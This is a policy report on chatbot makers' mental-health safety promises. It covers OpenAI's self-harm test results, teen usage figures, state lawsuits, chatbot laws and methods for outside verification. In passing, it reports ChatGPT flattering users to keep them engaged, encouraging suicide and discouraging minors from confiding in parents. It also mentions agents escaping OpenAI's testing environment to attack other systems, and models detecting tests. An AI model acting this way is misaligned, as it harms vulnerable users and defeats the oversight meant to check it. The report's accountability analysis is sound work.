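OpenAI has kept its promise to test later models for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, reports both tests, as does the August card for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still have a section on simulated mental health conversations.

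But by May, OpenAI's results used simulated conversations instead of the two sets of fixed conversations introduced in October 2025. OpenAI had a sound reason for the change, because the older tests had become so easy that they no longer showed differences between models. In October 2025 OpenAI had said its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm. But the simulations showed that 16% of messages from GPT-5.1 Instant, released a month later, broke the self-harm policy, and 18% broke the policy on psychosis and delusions.

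GPT-5.2 Instant did far better, breaking the self-harm policy in only 2.4% of messages. The figure rose to 7.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 8.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI correctly called the last two "largely comparable", but both were clearly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant, which is easy to miss when comparing each model only with the one before.

Comparing cards is even harder. The May and August cards give results for the same two models on tests with the same names. The table shows how often each model failed.

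| Self-harm test | Model | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.3 Instant | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Messages with images | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.7% | 12.9% |
| Messages with images | GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.8% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.3 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 in May's simulated conversations but slightly worse in August's. OpenAI warns generally that the tests change and says it uses the latest version of each older model, but it doesn't explain why the failure rates jumped. The simplest explanation is a harder test or a stricter grader, but until OpenAI confirms that, readers can't rule out that the models themselves got worse after release.

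OpenAI uses live trials as a second check, and both cards say they showed no increase in undesirable replies. Such a trial can easily miss a problem this rare. Among 100,000 users, about 150 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the share of those 150 who received a dangerous reply doubled from 2% to 4%, the number would rise from three people to six, which could happen by chance. OpenAI does not say how large the trials were, so it is hard to tell how reassuring the results are.

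In May OpenAI said it would investigate the disparities between its simulated tests and its live trials. In August it repeated the promise word for word, and the card's mental health section contains no findings from the first investigation.

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz saw no improvement in that model's mental health scores and pointed out that they measure only whether a reply violated policy. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer test that may help with this limitation. The company built it with more than 80 licensed experts, and it covers everyday situations, such as a difficult relationship or supporting a friend, as well as emergencies. The benchmark is open, so outsiders can now run one of OpenAI's mental health tests themselves, on any company's model. But other companies can also train their models to do well on it, so its scores will probably become less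 informative over time.

The closest thing to an outside check of OpenAI's claims is an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 chatbot versions released since May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by sharing anonymised information about how real people seek support from ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis, but sometimes still respond poorly when suicide comes up in fiction or roleplay. This supports OpenAI's claim of progress but can't confirm the 65% to 80% figure, which only OpenAI can calculate.

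### OpenAI's first report on teenagers

OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. They appeared in OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post that mainly announced a tool for planning college applications. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the main findings were:

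- Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average.
- Fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight.
- In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.
- Users with access to ChatGPT for Teens sent more messages about education.

The average is a poor guide to the teenagers most at risk. If 98 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and two used it for four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The figure for long sessions is more useful. OpenAI's reported internal estimate is 100 million weekly users under 18, so 2% could be close to two million people. Reuters doesn't say whether the 2% applies to a single day or a longer period.

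The result on break reminders needs a comparison, because a teenager who has been chatting for hours may be about to stop anyway. OpenAI could show reminders to half of a random group for a few weeks, withhold them from the other half, and count how many in each half stop within five minutes. The figure also leaves out teenagers who never see a reminder, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

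One would expect more schoolwork as term begins, whichever version of ChatGPT teenagers have. The effect of the teen version would be clearer if OpenAI compared similar teenagers with and without it over the same weeks.

None of the figures Reuters reported covers alerts to parents, which were a main complaint in the Institute's report that day. A parent would learn far more from the number of alerts sent, the time each took to arrive and the share that parents considered justified than from the average number of minutes.

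OpenAI had published more relevant figures in August, when its system card included scores for under-18s for the first time. In some of the hardest conversations about self-harm, 98.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies kept to the rules for teenagers. In similarly hard conversations about eating disorders, only 80.8% did, up from 63.5% for the previous model.

The card is unclear about whether that is progress. It reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, but a gain of 17 percentage points would normally be significant unless the test had only about 50 conversations or fewer. The card gives no sample size, and OpenAI may have meant something narrower. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra applied its limits for under-18s more consistently.

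### What do the other companies publish?

Anthropic comes closest to OpenAI in the figures it publishes. Its December 2025 post on user wellbeing gave absolute scores, which are easier to interpret than OpenAI's percentage reductions, and included some unflattering ones. At least in that post, Anthropic kept its promise to publish its methods and results. But it doesn't seem to have estimated how many Claude users are in crisis.

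Technical documents from Google, Meta or xAI may include comparable figures on users in distress or on how well the companies' chatbots respond, but no such figures have received much attention.

Google and Meta would find regular reporting easier than most companies would. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta already produce the kind of safety reports Adler had in mind, so they have staff and systems for counting harmful content. Chatbot conversations are private, which makes the work more delicate, but OpenAI has shown that a company can publish totals without revealing anyone's chats.

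Some of the most revealing figures about Character.AI, including the 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, became public because the company went bankrupt and had to tell a court what it was selling. These figures indicate how many children may have been exposed to its chatbots, but not how the chatbots responded to them.

### The penalty for publishing

A company can avoid headlines about a million suicidal people by publishing no figures about users in distress. Most criticisms of OpenAI's October figures rely on details that OpenAI chose to release, such as the clinicians' lower scores and how often they disagreed. Google and Meta have released too little for anyone to make the same criticisms of them, but that doesn't mean Gemini or Meta's assistant is safer.

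In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's warning that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu also notes that OpenAI put its claim of a 65% to 80% reduction in the subtitle of its post.

OpenAI's record partly supports that. It led with the live-traffic result and left the clinicians' smaller one for the body of the post. It has called the use of parental controls "encouraging" and the use of Trusted Contact "good" without giving numbers for either. But it has also published results it could have withheld, including GPT-5.6 Sol's worse performance on self-harm. The October 2025 addendum also shows that the updated GPT-5 gave false answers more often than before on a test of factual questions (52%, up from 49%).

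Critics can reduce the penalty for disclosure by judging it separately from performance. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the August self-harm result and criticism for releasing the model without explaining that result. A rule requiring all companies to publish the same types of figures on the same day would do more, because no company would stand out for publishing them.

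## When does a broken safety promise become a legal violation?

Breaking a voluntary promise isn't in itself illegal. In the US it can become a violation if what the company said, or left out, was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. Eleven states have sued OpenAI on roughly those grounds since June 2026, but by 5 December no court appeared to have decided whether any of its safety claims was deceptive. California, New York and several other governments have begun to impose duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised.

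### What makes a claim deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as teenagers, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
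3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", partly because the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer.

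Promises about the future are harder to judge. If a company sincerely promises a feature by October and releases it in November, it has missed a deadline but probably hasn't deceived anyone. A promise may be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, had no good reason to think it could, or went on repeating it after learning it was false.

Vague praise, such as "the friendliest chatbot in the world," usually doesn't break the law because reasonable people don't rely on it. Lawyers call this puffery. "Tested by 170 clinicians" isn't puffery because it is a factual claim.

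The same Act also bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company can break this rule without having promised anything.

State consumer laws use similar tests but often allow penalties sooner. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, then seeks fines if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation in its first case against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

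### Testing two of OpenAI's statements

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement on its website that safety is "core to our mission". Nobody can measure how central something is to a mission, so a court would probably treat this as a statement of values. To win on this statement, Florida would have to show that parents reasonably understood it as a factual claim, such as that OpenAI fixed known dangers before releasing a model.

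OpenAI's promise about parental alerts is much more specific. In September 2025 the company told parents who linked their accounts that it would contact them if its reviewers saw signs of acute distress. The promise was almost certainly material, since a parent might let a teenager use ChatGPT because of it.

When the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts produced no alerts, OpenAI pointed to a three-hour delay after accounts are linked. It hadn't made this delay clear to parents, and that omission could itself be deceptive.

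OpenAI has a defence, because it never promised to catch every crisis. The case would depend on what its internal records show about how often serious disclosures led to an alert. The claim was broadly true if 95% of them did, but it would be hard to defend if only 10% did and the company knew.

Many claims fall between these two. Florida also cites a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as helping to keep teenagers safe by default. "Helping" is vague, but "by default" suggests that protections are on without a parent doing anything, which would be false for a teenager whom age prediction mistakes for an adult.

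Florida also argues that OpenAI's advertisements are misleading because they don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. That argument seems weaker, because ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. But a small notice inside a product doesn't always make up for a misleading advertisement, particularly if people act on the advertisement before they see the notice.

### What the FTC has done

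In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell users and parents about risks. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so receiving one is not evidence of wrongdoing.

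In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that can precede a lawsuit. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny, which credits an Axios source (*FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

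This investigation followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, so it may have little to do with suicidal users or flattery. The request for marketing materials could still matter here because it would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew, which outsiders can't do.

### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state opens its complaint by citing OpenAI's page on parental controls and replying, "Not so." It accuses the company and Sam Altman personally of breaking the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and also claims negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children hooked on a tool that feigns compassion.

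According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the state's requests to the court include a ban on collecting children's data without notice and parental consent, a finding that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers, and an order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

A company could comply with an order about the word "safe" by changing its advertising and leaving its chatbot as it is. Florida seems to have recognised this limit. In late September it asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

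### The eight state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They say that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, and as "trustworthy and reliable". According to Bernard and Hendrix, they also accuse it of creating a false impression of safety in three other ways:

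- It relied on the reputation of a nonprofit after largely abandoning that status.
- It failed to keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.
- It gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+ despite the dangers.

The pledge on computing power is the most promising of these for a deception claim, because company records could show whether OpenAI kept it. Whether the pledge was material is less clear. Almost every parent sees an app's age rating, but a parent choosing a homework tool probably didn't know about this pledge.

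The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence, arguing that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people engaged. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to reveal personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling parents or friends, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

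Each state relies mainly on its own consumer protection law, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act. The states also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, which Montana treats as a breach of its privacy law. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That request goes far beyond correcting a misleading claim, and a judge may doubt that consumer law allows such limits.

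OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The point about perfection is fair, since no reasonable parent expects a chatbot never to fail. But OpenAI can't rebut a claim that it misled people before today's protections existed by listing those protections. Listing them could even lead to further claims, because independent testers found that the alerts and break reminders often didn't work.

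The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. But eight separate courts will consider them, which makes it more likely that at least one will rule on the central claim. The states may also hope for a settlement. They used a similar strategy against Meta, which settled with them for $942 million in August.

All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, but Democrats have since sued OpenAI too. In November Oregon announced a $2.035 billion lawsuit accusing OpenAI of "endangering kids and lying to parents about the safety" of its product, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). The state also wants stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

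California sued the same week over agents that escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and attacked other companies' computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a similar argument, though the case does not concern mental health. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Those assurances describe how the company worked, so internal records can show whether they were true. A court could use the same kind of evidence to decide whether a company kept a promise to test every chatbot for sycophancy.

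### What the courts have decided

The only ruling so far in these state cases seems to be procedural. In September 2026, a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court without deciding whether the company had misled anyone, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. No decision on Florida's request for an injunction had been reported by early December.

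OpenAI has argued in private injury suits that ChatGPT isn't a product. That defence matters less for deception claims, because consumer law generally covers services as well as products.

### Laws that replace promises with duties

Under a chatbot statute, a state only has to show that the company didn't do what the law required, not that it ran a misleading advertisement.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours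 that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, and the office must publish the data. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These reports will be useful, but a count of referrals, like OpenAI's count of hotlines shown to teenagers, leaves out the people in danger who didn't get one.

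New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and to remind users regularly that the chatbot isn't human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users can't sue under the law and companies don't have to publish their protocols. New Yorkers therefore have similar legal protections but less information about whether they work.

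Other laws take different approaches. The table shows what each will tell the public.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it makes public |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Crisis protocols now; referral counts from 2027 |
| New York companion law | In force | Only notices shown to users |
| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect January 2027 | Crisis protocols and referral counts |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | That users are talking to an AI |
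| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Nothing routinely, but courts can order disclosure to claimants |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force for some chatbots | Transparency reports from the largest services |
| Australian online safety codes | In force since March 2026 | Whatever the regulator chooses to publish |

The EU's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban may be hard to apply to ordinary flattery, because a regulator would have to show that the flattery distorted someone's behaviour and was likely to harm them seriously. The new Product Liability Directive may be more useful to families because it treats software as a product, covers medically recognised psychological harm, and lets courts order companies to hand over relevant evidence.

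The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. It covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate, but it left out some that only talk to one person at a time. In February 2026 the government said it would close that gap for illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, so the change would cover replies that do this, but probably not a user's months of unhealthy dependence on a chatbot.

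Australia's codes require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual material and content promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can also demand explanations from companies. In October 2025, it did so from four companion apps, including Character.AI.

The US has no federal equivalent. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The ban would make a promise like Character.AI's unnecessary, but every adult user would have to prove their age.

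### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI has also made promises directly to regulators. In October 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public mission. Its nonprofit parent was registered in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general could have objected. They agreed not to object after OpenAI gave them a list of commitments.

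The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several that bear on safety:

- Directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes or halt a model's release, even if it has passed the company's own risk tests.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.
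- OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

California's attorney general can take disputes over the agreement to San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent. This makes OpenAI's commitments much more binding than promises in a blog post. California would need to prove only that OpenAI had broken them, not that the commitments had misled consumers. But a parent can't enforce the agreement, and it sets no penalty.

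The commitment about teenagers is also the weakest, because OpenAI could probably satisfy it by doing almost anything for their safety. California could have enforced a more specific requirement, such as testing each new model on teen accounts.

The safety committee's power is more concrete. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as "a critical decision maker". Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody at the company had objected, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a review by a group critical of the restructuring.

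This is the best public evidence that someone at OpenAI can hold up a launch. Kolter's reported testimony doesn't give the reasons for any delay, so it doesn't show that concerns about flattery or suicidal users have ever caused one. Not For Private Gain also notes that OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. If a chatbot's replies about self-harm don't count, the committee may have had no say when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on them.

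The group also questions whether the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it hadn't named one by September. The two directors it had added sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Critics had raised similar worries from the start. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", as KPBS (2025) reported.

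The first annual report was due around the same time. OpenAI could use it to explain whether the committee considers mental health, but the agreement requires only that the report show progress towards the mission.

### Would punishing broken promises lead companies to promise less?

Deception law has the awkward side effect of discouraging specific promises. OpenAI's promise of alerts can create legal trouble for the company because it is specific, while a rival that says only that it "cares about families" takes little risk. A cautious lawyer would advise every company to delete dates and numbers, which would leave the public with fewer promises to check.

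There is some evidence that companies respond this way. A California law on catastrophic AI risks, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for not following it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to meet this requirement that was narrower than its existing one. For example, the older framework involves outside groups in testing, but under the new one OpenAI only "may" ask for their input. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version.

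The new document suggests that a company will be more careful about what it promises in writing once breaking a promise carries a fine. OpenAI kept the older framework in effect, so it didn't abandon its broader commitments, and it may have had good reasons to separate what the law required from what it chose to do.

A company that makes no safety promises still takes some risk. If it advertises a chatbot for teenagers and hides a serious known danger, the omission can be deceptive. Parents may also avoid products whose makers promise nothing, but only if they compare companies' safety claims, and most parents probably don't.

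Fixed duties are a better answer because companies can't avoid them by saying less. A company covered by SB 243 must publish a crisis protocol even if it has never mentioned suicide in its marketing. Microsoft and xAI, for which we found no specific promise, would have the same duties as OpenAI wherever the law covers their chatbots.

But fixed duties can be written loosely too. SB 243 leaves much of the protocol's content to the company, so a vague protocol might comply. Regulators could reduce the problem by going easier on companies that disclose a fault and fix it promptly than on those that hide it. They would still need to prosecute companies that knowingly make false claims, since parents can't put much trust in a promise if companies are never penalized for breaking it.

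### Should chatbot makers owe users a duty of care?

Some campaigners want a broader duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms, even if no statute listed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose this duty towards minors and to make companies test for child safety and publish the results.

Its main argument is that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments. It says that large AI companies had followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Even if the biggest firms kept every promise, teenagers could move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. A general duty would cover those chatbots too.

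A duty of care also adapts better than a list of required features. A law that requires a hotline banner doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a lonely teenager that it will miss them. Under a general duty, a court could ask whether the company should have foreseen that such replies would encourage dependence, even if legislators never considered them.

The group claims that a required risk assessment would probably have revealed ChatGPT for Teens' poor crisis referrals before launch. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it knew the model's self-harm results were worse. A duty of care would have let a court decide afterwards whether releasing the model was reasonable.

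Opponents' best argument is that "reasonable" is hard to define for a chatbot. Psychiatrists often disagree about what makes a good reply to someone in distress. A company that can't predict what a jury will decide may protect itself by showing hotlines constantly, refusing to discuss sadness or barring teenagers. Some teenagers would then lose a source of help, and others would turn to a less careful app. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots in October 2025, he warned that it could end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether.

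Companies may also challenge a duty to prevent harmful replies as a restriction on free speech, and federal courts have already blocked parts of an earlier California law on designing websites for children. Small developers would struggle more than OpenAI or Google to pay for testing and litigation.

A family would also still have to prove that the company's carelessness contributed to the harm, which is difficult and uncertain in cases such as Adam Raine's. A regulator could avoid that difficulty if the law let it act against poor precautions before anyone was hurt.

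The case for a duty of care towards minors seems stronger than the case against, provided the law also sets some minimum precautions. If a company had tested its chatbot on long conversations, fixed serious failures and published the results, a court could presume that it had acted reasonably unless a claimant proved otherwise. Companies would then know roughly what they had to do, and would have less reason to exclude teenagers. The arguments are more evenly matched for adults, who can reasonably want a chatbot that discusses dark subjects without treating them as patients.

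## What would let outsiders verify a safety promise?

Outsiders could check most promises about a chatbot's replies by testing it repeatedly through ordinary accounts, as long as the company had said what result would count as failure. Promises about what happens inside a company are harder to check, because that takes an auditor who can read its records, staff who can speak safely, or a court order. Six large AI companies agreed to outside audits in September 2026, but mental health is not among the risks named in their agreement.

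### How companies did on their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

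The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta scored 67% and Apple only 13%.

A "no" meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish any. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke nearly half their promises. Scores like these also can't support Americans for Responsible Innovation's claim that large AI companies followed only half of their White House commitments.

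OpenAI missed five points, including those for reporting limitations and empowering its trust and safety teams. So its habit of leaving limitations out of ChatGPT's update notices has some precedent.

The commitment on "protecting children" was so vague that Wang and colleagues struggled to score it. They gave Meta the point for working with two child protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. A company could meet that standard even if its chatbot encouraged a 13-year-old to talk all night.

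The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) were also narrow. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. OpenAI could therefore argue that they didn't cover its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model that was already a year old.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report their progress after six months. Companies and governments can supply that evidence in several ways, which differ in who has to cooperate.

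| Mechanism | Who must allow it | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Promises with a measure, threshold and date | The company | In part, by Character.AI, which set a date |
| Testing through ordinary accounts | Nobody, though terms of use may forbid it | ChatGPT's teen accounts |
| Audits of logs and classifiers | The company, unless a law requires them | Large online platforms in the EU |
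| Mandatory incident reports | Legislators | Prescription drugs |
| Regular prevalence figures | The company, unless a law requires them | YouTube and Meta, for harmful posts |
| Data access for researchers | The company, unless a law requires it | Large online platforms in the EU |
| Whistleblower protection | Legislators | California, for catastrophic AI risks |
| Outside monitors | A court, or a settlement | Facebook's privacy programme |

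### Promises a company could fail

In October 2025 OpenAI described a five-step process for making ChatGPT safer: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach, reduce the risks, and keep measuring and improving. In a critique published by Georgetown Law (2025), three former US consumer protection officials complained that OpenAI hadn't explained why it chose some mental health problems and left out others, such as substance abuse. The process has a more basic weakness as a promise, because OpenAI could follow all five steps while ChatGPT got worse.

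If a promise specifies a measure, a threshold and a date, outsiders can see whether the company has kept it. But the company usually picks the measure, and it may pick one that is easy to meet. For example, a company that promises to show a helpline in 95% of the conversations its own classifier flags could reach 95% by flagging only the most obvious cases. A better promise would cover every conversation in which independent clinicians think the user needs help.

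### Testing through ordinary accounts

Outsiders can test a chatbot through ordinary accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with teen accounts. They see the same product as the public, unlike testers who use the API. They can start immediately and repeat the test after every update.

A company might still recognise testers, because dozens of new accounts sending similar messages from one office don't look like ordinary users. It could then fix the replies to those prompts without fixing the wider problem. Testers can make this harder by using older accounts in different places and writing new prompts each time.

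Testers also take a legal risk if a company's terms forbid automated use or deliberate attempts to produce harmful replies. The companies averaged only 34% on the White House commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers may fear legal reprisals. Companies could remove much of that fear by promising not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

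Testing alerts requires more care, because a fake crisis takes up a human reviewer's time and could send police to someone's home. Testers could give a sealed schedule of the tests to a third party, who would step in if a reviewer was about to call for help. The results would still be meaningful because the reviewers wouldn't know which cases were tests.

### What 300 conversations can prove

Suppose testers hold 300 independent conversations and the chatbot handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of conversations gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

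That is a good result for a small test, but even a 1% failure rate could affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such conversation, a 1% failure rate would mean 12,000 bad conversations a week. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 test conversations without a failure.

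Testers more often need to check a claimed success rate. If a company claims 95% and testers want to know whether the true rate is closer to 90%, they need about 150 conversations by the usual formula. This assumes they accept a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim and want an 80% chance of detecting that the claim is false if the true rate is 90%.

In a test of 150 conversations, outsiders would expect seven or eight failures if the chatbot succeeds 95% of the time, and 15 if it succeeds 90% of the time. They should reject the 95% claim if they see 13 or more. A chatbot that succeeds 95% of the time would fail at least 13 times in only about 4% of tests. One that succeeds 90% of the time would do so in about 75% of tests, slightly short of the target because failures come in whole numbers.

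In this test, the company gets the benefit of the doubt. If the company instead had to show that its chatbot was better than 90%, the same formula would give about 185 conversations.

These numbers hold only if the conversations are independent. Testers who write 30 scripts and run each one ten times have 300 conversations but much less information, because runs of the same script tend to have similar results. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same script, the 300 conversations give only as much information as about 107 independent ones. Finding no failures would then support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2.8%.

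A chatbot could pass 3,000 conversations with simulated users and still do badly with real ones, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix this. The 95% confidence accounts for chance in which conversations are drawn from the testers' collection, but not for the possibility that real people write differently. A simulated user may be more explicit than someone who is ashamed, and more coherent than someone who hasn't slept for three days. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

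**Unannounced updates** may lead testers to test two products without knowing it. If a new version arrives halfway through the 300 conversations, each version has passed only 150, which supports a failure rate below about 2%. An average can also hide a sharp decline. If a version that succeeds 98% of the time is replaced halfway through a 150-conversation test by one that succeeds 88% of the time, there would be about 10 or 11 failures in all. The product would pass, although the version now in use is clearly worse than the company claims.

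Companies often try a new version on some users first, so two testers may get different models on the same day. A version number on every chat would help a lot, provided it also changed when the company altered the system prompt, classifiers or routing.

### The audits that attorneys general asked for

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot replies (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). Anthropic, Apple and Replika also received the letter (Gizmodo, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*).

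The states asked the companies to let outsiders, such as academics and civil society groups, audit their models for these replies. The auditors would be able to test a model before its release without retaliation and publish their findings "without prior approval from the company", according to the letter as quoted by Storyboard18. The last condition is the most valuable, because if a company can veto publication, the public will mostly see the audits that went well.

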